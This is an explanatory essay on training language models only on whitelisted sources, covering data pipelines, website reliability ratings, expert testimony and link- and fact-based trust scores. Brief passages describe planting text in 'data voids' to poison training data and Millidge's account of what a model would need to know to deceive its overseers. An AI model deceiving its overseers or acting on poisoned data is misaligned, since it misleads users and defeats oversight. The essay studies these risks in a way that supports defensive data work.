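# Training AI Only on Trusted Sources: Whitelists and the Problem of Telling Reliable Text from Unreliable

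## The proposal and the problems it is meant to solve

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a corpus, a collection of documents that its developers gather mostly from the public web. Anything in those documents, true or false, can shape what the model later writes. Some people who work on data quality, computer security and AI safety therefore want developers to choose documents by their source. Developers would draw up a list of approved sources, called a whitelist, and train the model only on documents from those sources.

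The fullest version of the whitelist allows only work that credible authors published before a cutoff date, raw sensor data, and sources whose origin someone has verified. Developers currently collect text in a very different way.

### How a model gets its text

Collecting training data starts with a crawler, software that follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Many developers take their copies from Common Crawl and add books, academic papers and open-source code. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes Common Crawl as a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Common Crawl does not filter for copyright status, personal information or quality. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the archive holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

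Beam, a model the company Reflection released in 2026, illustrates the later stages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives figures for most of the process. Reflection began with 245 billion raw web pages from Common Crawl and other suppliers. Its software extracted the readable text from each page and discarded exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. A person who spent one second on each would need about three thousand years.

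Filtering comes next, though the order of the steps varies from team to team. Simple rules discard pages that are too short or whose words have an odd average length, and small models called classifiers score the rest. These filters can remove most of the text. For *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run that outsiders can audit, the developers took a public set of educational web pages and kept only those that scored at least 3 for educational value, which was about a quarter of them. The score reflects how useful a page looks for teaching, not whether it is true, so a fluent falsehood can score well. Filters can also remove useful text. Reflection calculated that, of the web text on mathematics, code and science it chose to keep, one widely used set of rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent.

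Deduplication has to catch near copies and repeated fragments as well as identical pages. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that a single drop-down menu of month names appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the developers ranked their collections. When the same document appeared in two of them, they kept the copy from the higher-ranked one, so they chose Wikipedia's copy over Common Crawl's. This ranks sources, but only to decide which copy of a document to keep.

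Developers next decide on the mix, meaning how much of each kind of text to use and how often to repeat it. They count text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Reflection had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and repeated some of them, especially code, to reach 23.8 trillion. The model is then trained on the mix in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely next time. Ordinarily nothing marks who wrote a passage, so a sentence from a medical journal leads to much the same adjustment as the same sentence from a scam site.

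The largest training corpora are more than a thousand times the size of the smallest. The corpus for *Manacá-1B* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model, is at the small end because its developers chose provenance over scale. Provenance is the record of where a document came from, who made it, when, and what has changed since.

| Corpus described in | Tokens | Make-up |
|---|---|---|
| *Manacá-1B* | 20 billion | 73% general web text, 24% legal documents, 3% Wikipedia |
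| *OPEN-1B* | 450 billion | about 80% from the web |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 2.8 trillion | about 10% curated books, encyclopedias and papers; 6% code |
| *K2-Horizon* | 22 trillion | about 10 trillion tokens written by AI |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 23.8 trillion | 40% general web text, 35% code, 24% science and mathematics |

Epoch AI estimates that the datasets used to train language models have been growing 3.7-fold a year. Outsiders know little about the largest of them, because companies that keep their models private usually share only basic facts, such as the number of tokens and the main sources.

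### A family of proposals

A whitelist would reverse the order of this work. Someone would judge the sources first, and only then would any text come in.

Credible publications might include journals, reference works and established newspapers up to the end of 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. Sensor data means readings from instruments such as thermometers, satellites and seismographs, which have no author who could be mistaken or want to deceive. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* similarly distinguishes direct measurements from people's claims. Verified sources can be from any date, as long as someone has checked their provenance.

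No single paper sets out the whole plan, but several proposals each contain part of it. *Data Provenance and Source Vetting*, from the financial industry's open-source foundation, FINOS, has the strictest wording. It requires all training data to come from "trusted, approved sources". *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, more mildly recommends using only data from authoritative sources "to the extent possible". Neither document sets a cutoff date or singles out sensors.

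Working whitelists exist, but they select text on criteria other than reliability. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) contains eight terabytes of text in the public domain or under an open licence. At the usual rate of about four characters per token, that is roughly 2 trillion tokens, about a seventh of Beam's distinct text. For one part of the collection, made up of question-answering and similar datasets, the text had to be English or code, no model could have written it, an audit had to have found an open licence, and the original sources had to be in the public domain. None of these conditions concerns whether the text is true, so a medical manual from 1890 would satisfy them all.

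A whitelist is also less selective when its entries are broad, as the Manacá corpus shows. Its developers admitted three named sources, but one is a large web corpus that supplies most of the text. Approving a dataset means approving every site in it, along with everyone who can post on those sites.

### What happens to unknown sources

A blocklist, unlike a whitelist, names the sources to exclude and admits everything else. If somebody had rated every source, the two lists would produce the same corpus. But suppose raters have examined only fifty sites out of a thousand, approving thirty and rejecting twenty. A developer who uses the approvals as a whitelist trains on thirty sites. Using the rejections as a blocklist adds the 950 sites that nobody examined, for a total of 980.

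The unexamined share is probably even larger on the real web. NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings to AI developers, says in *Detox Your AI* that it covers 35,000 news and information sources. If each had 100,000 pages, which is generous for a local paper, together they would supply 3.5 billion pages, under 4 per cent of the 97 billion in Beam's pool. News ratings mostly don't cover repair manuals, hobby forums or personal pages.

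The default for unrated sources decides what happens to most of the web, and each default leads to a different kind of mistake. A whitelist excludes a retired engineer's accurate notes on pumps because nobody has rated them, while a blocklist admits a site that somebody registered last week. Someone who wants to plant text needs only a new web address to get past a blocklist of sites, but needs a way into an approved source to get past a whitelist. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches AI safety, observes that a smaller corpus is also easier to audit.

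Even so, much of what researchers propose and developers do is closer to a blocklist. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, want the law to require developers to filter harmful or malicious content out of their training data, which leaves everything else in. They concede that people disagree about what counts as harmful, and that a model may need to see racist text to recognise racism. The AI company Anthropic has experimented with such filtering, judging documents by content regardless of source. Its most accurate classifier for harmful text used a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus, so the company used a smaller, slightly less accurate classifier instead. Avoiding that expense is part of the appeal of judging sources.

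Another option, which avoids choosing a default, is to label some text "true" and some "false" and leave the rest in the corpus as "unknown", as Trott suggests in *Recursion in AI is scary but let's talk solutions*.

### Four kinds of unwanted text

People who argue for parts of a whitelist have different worries. Data-quality researchers worry about false claims, such as a page saying that the measles vaccine causes autism. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) lists misinformation, hate speech and personal data among the things that web corpora inevitably contain. It argues for dealing with them before training because some developers release their models for download. A company can filter the answers of a model it runs itself, but not those of a copy on someone else's computer. Checks on the data have been limited, however. A 2021 audit by Luccioni and Viviano covered 1 per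 cent of Common Crawl's files, about 81 gigabytes, because they lacked the hardware for more.

Some developers think this worry is exaggerated. The K2-Horizon team did not check most of its AI-written training text for errors. It argues that if a document contains "2+2=5", one token is wrong, and discarding the document would waste the tokens around it, which are still good examples of how text continues. This is a good argument for accidental errors, which point in no particular direction and tend to cancel out over trillions of tokens. It is much weaker for an article written to persuade readers of something false, and weaker still when many pages repeat the same falsehood.

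Tech Policy Press' *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* describes groups that look for "data voids", subjects on which hardly anyone has written, and plant text in them by building authoritative-looking websites around an obscure term. A crawler that collects those sites will find little else on the subject. Hausenloy and colleagues write that an attacker may need few resources or skills to alter pages that developers commonly scrape.

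The NSA and its partner security agencies worry about this because a model learns its decision logic from data, so whoever can manipulate the data can manipulate the logic. They warn against assuming that web-scale datasets are clean, accurate or free of malicious content, and they want organisations to trace where data came from and record each change in a signed log. Their guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including defence contractors and infrastructure operators. These organisations can often name their data suppliers, but a developer with 97 billion web pages cannot. When an organisation takes a finished model from someone else, the agencies ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data. Like a blocklist, this certification doesn't cover a planted page that nobody has noticed.

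A third category is AI-written text, such as a product review that a chatbot wrote and somebody posted under a human name. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues fear that models trained repeatedly on such text will deteriorate. They see text collected before 2022 as the safe supply, since methods for detecting AI-written text do not work very well. They compare this older text to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which makers of sensitive instruments still need because it carries so little radiation. Much of their case is about competition. Firms that gathered text early hold a stock that newcomers cannot buy at any reasonable price, and the paper raises the possibility of requiring those firms to share it, perhaps through a trustee that charges fees.

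It is debatable whether AI-written text is a contaminant. The K2-Horizon team deliberately put about 10 trillion tokens of it into a 22-trillion-token corpus. But the team knew which text was artificial, had designed the prompts for variety, and removed passages that were truncated or looped endlessly. Nobody has done any of this for the chatbot-written reviews in a web crawl. The strongest case for a cutoff date is that it would exclude AI text no one has identified.

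Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, worry instead that some text, such as a story in which an AI deceives its makers, may teach a model to behave badly. Cam, Radmard and colleagues report in *Alignment Pretraining* that models pretrained on text about misaligned AIs, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, become less aligned themselves. Beren Millidge had earlier argued for removing such material for a different reason, in *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023). A model would need to know several things to deceive its overseers, including that it is a model in training, how training works, what the overseers look for and how they might inspect its internal workings. Much of this information is on the web. Millidge would drop the main alignment forums and machine-learning preprints, which he guesses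 hold about 80 per cent of the relevant material. He answers the objection that a model without this knowledge could not help with alignment research by saying that developers could test the model first and teach it the subject afterwards.

This aim fits badly with the rest of the whitelist. A 2019 alignment paper by respected researchers is accurate, human-written and correctly dated, so it would pass every test of source and date. Excluding it would also require a rule about content.

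### Questions for every document

A developer might receive an article on a drug's side effects that carries the name of a medical journal and the date March 2019. The developer would need to know whether the source is reliable, the date is true, the origin is proved and the content is genuine. The journal's good name shows that people trust it, but not that it is right about this class of drugs. Burden and colleagues, who have hopes for pre-2022 text, warn that anyone can easily change a date stamp. The origin is also hard to establish, because the copy may have passed through a crawler, an aggregator and a data vendor, and anybody can type a journal's name at the top of a page. A digital signature can show that a file has not changed since somebody signed it, but not that the contents are correct. Even if the journal is excellent, the date accurate and the file authentic, the study may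 report on patients who never existed.

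## What makes a source reliable, and who rates it

A source's credibility is raters' judgement of how trustworthy it is. Its reliability is how often its claims are true, on a given subject and over a given period. A medical journal can be highly credible but less reliable. Developers want reliable text, but nobody can check billions of pages for truth, so they have to base a whitelist on somebody's judgement of credibility. The whitelist's value depends on how closely that judgement matches the sources' reliability.

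### Subject, period and motive

Few sources are equally reliable about everything. Suppose a newspaper prints 900 claims about elections, of which 95 per cent are true, and 100 about medicine, of which 60 per cent are true. With 91.5 per cent of its claims true overall, a rater would probably approve the whole paper. A model trained on it would learn medicine from claims of which 40 per cent are false. Lin, Lasser and colleagues concede in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) that giving a website a single rating means assuming that its content is of even quality, which is "rarely (and perhaps never) the case". They add that low-rated sites often reprint sound reports from agencies such as the Associated Press.

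Reliability also changes over time. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, built a program that rates a website from its articles and gives more weight to recent ones. An article from the site's latest year counts fully, one from the year before counts half, and one from the year before that a third. With this weighting, the program's accuracy in rating how factual a site is rose from 90 to 95 per cent. Accuracy here meant matching the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a rating site, so the program became better at imitating a rater. Favouring recent articles also suits a reader deciding whether to trust a site today, but a developer collecting the site's archive needs to know how reliable it was in 2012 to judge its articles from that year.

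A source can be wrong because it lacks knowledge or because it has a reason to mislead. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, then opening your eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. The speaker may be sincere but is not competent to describe the cars. An expert witness whom defence lawyers hire again and again knows the subject but earns a living from one kind of answer, which can bias even an honest opinion. Evidence of competence, such as training and access to the facts, is therefore weak evidence of honesty, and a curator has to look for both.

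### How an outsider can judge an expert

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, without first becoming an expert. He distinguishes people who have many true beliefs in a field, and the skill to answer new questions in it, from people who only have a reputation for this. This is the difference between reliability and credibility. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track record. Someone choosing training data is a novice in nearly every field, and only some of this evidence is available for millions of documents.

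Arguments are the least practical kind of evidence. A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true, but can notice when only one side answers every objection. Goldman accepts this as weak evidence, but warns that practised debaters can look better informed than they are. Most documents in a corpus also aren't part of a debate.

Agreement is much easier to measure, since a computer can count how many pages make the same claim. But the count can mislead badly when the pages copy each other. Suppose a journal would endorse a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. Its endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a reader who started at even odds should now be 80 per cent confident. If a second journal is just as good and works independently, its endorsement multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. In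 general, when source X has already endorsed claim H, an endorsement from source Y multiplies the odds by

P(Y endorses H, given that X did and H is true) ÷ P(Y endorses H, given that X did and H is false).

If Y repeats everything X publishes, both probabilities are 1 and the odds do not change. The same holds if Y repeats 40 per cent of what X publishes, true and false alike, because 0.4 divided by 0.4 is also 1. Even a thousand sources that copy X in this way would leave the odds unchanged. Goldman compares such sources to the followers of a guru.

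David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that relying on how many sources agree is often a bad idea, but argues that this principle about dependent sources is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Copying can carry information. An editor who checks agency reports by phone and reprints only those that hold up is more likely to reprint a true report than a false one, so the reprint should raise a reader's confidence in the report. But a curator of web text rarely knows whether anyone checked a report before copying it.

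Credentials are easy to check, and "credible authors" in the whitelist proposal mostly means authors who have them. Goldman treats a credential as another form of agreement, because established members of a field certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs they consider fundamental. A field that is mistaken will therefore certify people who have learned its mistakes. He cites Robyn Dawes's criticism of the mental health professions, which had many credentialed practitioners but poor evidence of real expertise.

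A curator could also consider authors' interests, at least where they disclose their funding. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they already expect to do well, which may explain part of the gap, but it is still large enough that a curator of medical text would want to know who funded each study.

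Goldman thinks track record may be the best evidence of reliability. A novice today can't judge an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in the next century, but anyone there on the day can see whether it was right. This test suits training data unusually well because so much of the data is old. A curator in 2026 can compare what a newspaper predicted in 2015 with what happened. The work is slow because somebody has to extract the claims and look up the outcomes separately for each source and subject. The test also works only for claims that later events settle.

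*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and recommends giving up on the problem. A reader who is unsure which expert to believe can suspend judgement, but a developer who does so must still decide whether to train on a document.

### The organisations that rate websites

Professional raters mostly assess news sites. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. Analysts mark each one as a pass or a fail, with no partial points.

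| What a site must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoid publishing false or seriously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gather and present information responsibly | 18 |
| Correct errors openly and regularly | 12.5 |
| Handle the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoid deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Disclose ownership and funding | 7.5 |
| Label advertising | 7.5 |
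| Say who is in charge, and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Name its writers, with contact details or biographies | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60 out of 100. Several of the criteria concern good practice more than truth, so a site can be rated unreliable without publishing a single false statement. For example, an anonymous, opinionated site about water policy could get all its facts right and still lose 12.5 points for publishing no corrections, 12.5 for mixing news with opinion, 7.5 for hiding its owner and 10 for naming neither an editor nor its writers, which would leave it with 57.5. A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria, by publishing falsehoods and reporting irresponsibly, would keep 60 points and count as "Credible with Exceptions", though in practice it would probably lose the points for corrections too.

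The criteria make more sense for their original purpose, warning readers, than for choosing training data. NewsGuard assesses whether a visitor to a site risks being misled, so a site that once published significant falsehoods can pass if it has stopped doing so and no longer features the old ones prominently. A visitor may never find those articles, but a crawler collects them along with the rest. Sites that mainly host users' posts get a description but no score, which leaves much of the web's conversation unrated. NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* puts the company's coverage at more than 95 per cent of engagement with online sources, but engagement measures people's attention, and an unread article can count for as much in a corpus as a widely read one.

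Media Bias/Fact Check, which Dave Van Zandt founded, rates sites separately for factual reporting and political bias, so a developer could in principle admit a site that is partisan but accurate. Lin and colleagues obtained its ratings for 3,216 sources in 2022. Higher scores on the factual scale are worse. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* explains that a site scoring 7 or more out of 10 is rated "low" or "very low".

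Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of "perennial sources", those whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. They classify each as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and "deprecate" the worst, which strongly discourages other editors from citing them. The list has several hundred entries, far fewer than the commercial ratings, but some of its entries are more precise. The editors rate Fox News's coverage of politics and science separately from its other news, and *Newsweek* before 2013 separately from *Newsweek* since. They also warn that a source's absence from the list doesn't indicate whether it is reliable. Editors may never have been asked about it, or it may be so obviously good or bad that they didn't need to discuss it.

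### What agreement between raters can show

Lin and colleagues collected six sets of ratings, which together covered 11,520 websites. NewsGuard's was the largest, with 8,178, and the smallest came from eight professional fact-checkers who had rated 60. The researchers put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared raters on the sites they had in common. The correlations ran from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that two raters' scores rise and fall in perfect step and 0 that they have no such relation. Some of the scores look like this:

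| Website | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Iffy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1 |
| *Chicago Tribune* | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | no rating | 0.00 | 1 |

The perfect score in the bottom row is an artefact, because the Iffy index is a blocklist and the researchers gave a 1 to every site not on it.

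To produce one score for each site, the researchers first used software to estimate the missing ratings. Leaving out the Iffy index, the other five raters had made only about 16,500 of the 57,600 judgements needed to cover every site. The researchers then calculated the single combination of ratings that captured the most variation, 68 per cent of the total. Reuters scored highest, at 1.00, and Natural News lowest, at 0.00. The original correlations are better evidence of agreement than the completed data, because the researchers produced several versions of the completed data and kept the one in which the raters correlated most.

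Raters with different criteria produce similar rankings, which is good evidence that they are measuring something real. Their agreement settles clear cases, such as whether Reuters is more reliable than Natural News, but it is less useful near the middle of the scale, where a whitelist has to draw its line. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, an audit of ratings from 2019 to 2024 in nine countries, found that a few very large sites, including Breitbart and the German tabloid *Bild*, score close to NewsGuard's cut-off of 60. If analysts re-rate one of these sites and its score moves by a few points, the whole site can switch between trustworthy and untrustworthy. For a developer, that would mean adding or removing the site's entire archive.

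Goldman's argument about copying also applies to the raters. The Iffy index takes its entries from Media Bias/Fact Check, so agreement between the two is partly one judgement counted twice. Another of the six sets combines lists from several media and fact-checking organisations. Even raters who work separately can share assumptions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a bias common to all six sets would survive in the combined score. Language models are a clear example of raters with shared assumptions. In a study cited by Eldifrawi and colleagues, nine models' ratings of website credibility correlated with each other at 0.79 but with those of human experts at only about 0.50.

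Reputable sources can also all be wrong about the same thing. In 2002 and 2003 many leading American newspapers repeated official claims that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors later found none. Raters would have agreed, with good reason, that these were high-quality papers, so a whitelist built on their ratings would have let in many copies of the same error.

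The combined list also covers only about one in four thousand of the 45 to 50 million websites in each monthly snapshot of Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues' *CrediBench* (2026), a dataset for predicting credibility automatically.

### Credible authors and their record

For scientific text, a whitelist would rely on peer review, in which other researchers read a paper before a journal accepts it. Reviewers normally assess the manuscript without repeating the work. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published psychology studies. Results were statistically significant in 97 per cent of the original studies and 36 per cent of the repeats. A failed repeat does not prove the original wrong, and psychology may be worse than other fields, but these papers had qualified authors and appeared in respected journals.

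Other papers are fraudulent from the start. Paper mills are businesses that sell manuscripts, or places on their author lists, to researchers who need publications. In 2023 Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 articles after finding widespread manipulation of its peer review. In 2020 even *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two of the most prestigious medical journals, retracted studies of COVID-19 patients because nobody could verify the hospital records that a company called Surgisphere said it held.

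Honest authors can also spread bad data. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes a collection of children's photographs on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. Its creator had taken the pictures from websites related to autism to train a model to detect autism from a face. Nobody had verified the images. By December 2025, an estimated 90 or more published papers had used them. A reviewer finally noticed the problem at the publication stage, and investigations and dozens of retractions followed. Springer Nature alone retracted or removed nearly 40 publications.

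A developer who counted those papers would have found 90 that seemed to support the idea that software can recognise autism in a photograph, but all of them relied on the same worthless dataset. A whitelist of journals would have admitted them all, and a developer who had already downloaded them would have needed to follow the retractions to remove them. Dominy quotes Felix Ritchie, a specialist in data access, who wants a register of validated datasets and would have journals refuse papers that use anything else. That would be a whitelist for the data behind papers. It is feasible where an institution pays for the checking, as the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy does with full-time staff who validate new data. Elizabeth Green, a colleague of Ritchie's, cautions that locking data away is not necessarily the answer, because open collections such as DermAtlas, a database of skin conditions,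 help doctors diagnose very rare diseases.

Authors' names can be unreliable in journalism too. In August 2025 *Wired* and *Business Insider* removed articles by "Margaux Blanchard", a freelance writer who appears never to have existed. Both outlets would have passed most tests of credibility. Under NewsGuard's criteria, a site can lose 5 points for mostly using pseudonyms, but an invented name with a full biography would not lower its score until somebody exposed it.

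### Who draws up the list

In July 2025 *Business Insider* found a list of approved and banned websites in an open Google Drive folder. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the list belonged to Surge AI, a contractor whose workers wrote prompts and answers for fine-tuning Anthropic's model Claude. Fine-tuning is a later and much smaller stage than pretraining. The workers could use more than 120 sites, including those of Harvard University, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic. They had to avoid more than 50 others, including those of Stanford University, the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the scientific publisher Wiley.

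Differences in reliability don't explain why the list approved Harvard and banned Stanford. Tom's Guide suggested that the most likely reason was licensing or copyright, though neither Anthropic nor Surge AI confirmed this. Surge AI, a contractor for Anthropic, had reportedly drawn up the list on its own. Anthropic said it had not known about the list, and learned of it from a reporter.

Publishers also affect which sources a developer can use. CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence* argues that many of the most credible American news outlets block AI companies' crawlers or are still negotiating licences, while state propaganda is free to collect. The article is about the sources that chatbots cite, but blocking training crawlers skews a training corpus in the same way. A developer could whitelist every reliable American newspaper and still be unable to train on many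 of them.

Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe how ordinary business decisions of this kind change what AI systems draw on without the public seeing it. Most of their evidence concerns the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from 3.83 to 0.52 per cent in August 2026, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. Their example from training is Google's winning bid of $10 million for the internal records of Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt carrier. The sale, which was not yet final when they wrote, includes about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages. Such records could pass strict tests of origin and date, since the emails are authentic and mostly written by people. But working companies do not sell their emails, so a model that learned about business from this kind of material would learn mainly from businesses that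 failed, and rating each source for accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The most heated argument is about politics. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, records accusations that NewsGuard favours traditional newspapers and is biased against conservative outlets. NewsGuard denies this. On a podcast from the Penn State News Literacy Initiative, NewsGuard's Sofia Rubinson replied that liberals criticise the company too. That is a weak defence, because a biased rater can annoy both sides. NewsGuard's better defences, described in its *News Reliability Ratings*, are that its criteria are public, so any publisher can see how to earn a high score, and that its analysts ask publishers for comment before publishing a failing mark.

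Some independent evidence also comes from Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, which attributes the low scores of small, highly partisan sites to their lack of the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard's criteria reward. If so, the analysts are applying the criteria evenly, but that doesn't show that the criteria are right for choosing training text. They favour outlets that can afford editors and a corrections page, and a developer who adopts the scores will favour those outlets too.

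## Calculating reliability for millions of websites

Expert ratings cover about 11,500 of the 45 to 50 million websites in each monthly map of the web that Kondrup and colleagues built from Common Crawl. The maps leave out sites with fewer than three links to or from other sites. At one site per working day, 10,000 analysts would need about twenty years to rate 50 million sites, and many of the sites would be gone by then. A whitelist that reaches beyond well-known publishers therefore needs scores that a computer can calculate. Researchers have tried to calculate them from the links between sites, the facts that sites state, and examples that experts have already rated.

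### Trust passed along links

Good websites seldom link to bad ones. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, used this observation to find spam, meaning pages made to mislead search engines, among 31 million sites. They examined 1,250 sites by hand and chose 178 as trusted "seeds", each run by an identifiable organisation such as a university or a company.

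Their program, TrustRank, divides trust equally among the seeds and then passes it along links. It repeats this calculation twenty times for every site:

new trust = 0.85 × (sum of the trust that linking sites pass on) + 0.15 × (starting share)

Each linking site passes on its own trust divided by the number of sites it links to. The starting share is 1/178 for a seed and zero for any other site. If a university's site has a trust of 0.004 and links to 20 sites, each of the 20 receives 0.85 × 0.004 ÷ 20, or 0.00017. If one of those has no other trust and links to ten more sites, each of the ten receives about 0.000014. The researchers made trust fade with distance because they were less sure of sites further from a seed. They divided it among the links because they thought people who add hundreds of links choose them less carefully.

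To test the scores, the researchers used 748 sites they had classified by hand, including 135 spam sites. The highest-scoring sites included almost no spam. PageRank, a similar calculation that starts from all sites equally, did worse, and almost 20 per cent of the sites in its second-highest group were spam. But a whitelist also needs to include less prominent sites, and TrustRank was much weaker there. A cut-off that kept 55 per cent of the good sites produced a list that was 86 per cent good, compared with 82 per cent for the whole sample. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so they received no trust, however good they were.

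Links are also easy to manipulate. In the researchers' seven-page example, a bad page scored 0.13 and a good one 0.12, because another good page had linked to the bad one. They describe spammers who post links on unmoderated message boards, or who copy useful manuals onto their own sites to attract links. Buying links would also work, since a site that paid the university for one of its 20 links would receive the same 0.00017 as a site that had earned one. *Topical TrustRank*, a later paper, explains that spammers do this because more search traffic may bring a commercial site more profit. Companies that want chatbots to recommend their products would have a similar reason to pay to get onto a whitelist.

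Even without manipulation, TrustRank measures whether a site is trying to deceive search engines, not whether it is factually reliable. A sincere site about herbal cures could be wrong on every page and still count as good.

### Agreement on facts

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to measure accuracy directly. Google's software had extracted 2.8 billion statements from more than two billion pages. Each statement had a subject, an attribute and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". They defined a source's accuracy as the probability that a value it gives is correct, so a site isn't penalized for stating only a few facts.

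Nobody knows in advance which of the 2.8 billion statements are true, so the program estimates the facts and the accuracy of the sources together. It can begin by assuming that every source has an accuracy of 0.8. It uses these accuracies to calculate how likely each claim is to be true, then resets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its claims. It repeats these two steps until the numbers settle. Methods of this kind are called truth discovery.

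When a source of accuracy A supports a value, its vote has the weight

ln(n × A ÷ (1 − A)),

where n is the number of possible false values. The source gives the true value with probability A and any particular false value with probability (1 − A) ÷ n. Dividing the first by the second shows how strongly its claim favours that value, and taking the logarithm lets the program add up the votes.

Suppose a composer was born in one of eleven towns, so there are ten possible wrong answers. One source with an accuracy of 0.9 names Linz, and its vote has a weight of ln 90, or 4.50. Two sources with an accuracy of 0.6 name Graz, and their votes each have a weight of ln 15, or 2.71. If the two sources are independent, their combined weight is 5.42, which exceeds that of the better source. These weights correspond to probabilities of 69 per cent for Graz and 28 per cent for Linz, with the rest spread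 over the other nine towns. Two mediocre sources can outvote a good one because they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently when there are ten possible wrong answers.

If one of them copied the other, Graz has only one independent vote. Linz then wins by 4.50 to 2.71, with a probability of 79 per cent against 13 per cent for Graz.

The program's next step makes an undetected copy more harmful. Suppose one of the sources that named Graz also made three other claims, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. Together with the 0.69 for Graz, these average 0.76, so the program raises the source's estimated accuracy from 0.6 to 0.76 and the weight of its vote from 2.71 to 3.46. If Graz is wrong, the program has given the source credit for an error, and the source will have more influence over other facts in the next round.

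### How shared mistakes reveal copying

Two accurate encyclopedias will agree about most things without either having copied the other. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed that shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80 per cent of its values from the other source. Two independent sources would both give the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, compared with 0.768 if one copied, so a shared correct answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2. Independent sources would give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or 0.004, compared with about 0.161 if one copied, so each shared mistake multiplies the odds by about 40.

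The program then gives a vote less weight the more likely it is to be a copy. With the same 80 per cent assumption, Linz wins the vote in the earlier example once the probability of copying exceeds about 42 per cent.

The researchers tested this on 877 online bookshops, which often listed different authors for the same book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Books with the correct authors |
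|---|---|
| Count every shop equally | 71% |
| Weight shops by estimated accuracy | 79% |
| Discount likely copies | 83% |
| Do both | 87% |
| Do both, and count similar author lists as partial agreement | 89% |

They also found that how often other shops copied a shop was a poor guide to its accuracy. A simple vote among only the ten shops that others seemed to copy most gave the correct authors for 58 per cent of the books.

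Copy detection also gives some protection against people who spread falsehoods on purpose, though less if they are careful. In simulations with 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 crude copies of one false source could not change any accepted fact. When the falsifiers were accurate about everything else and copied only 80 per cent of their values from each other, four of them were enough to change one fact. Changing five facts took more than 700, so the method is much better at stopping many falsehoods than a single one.

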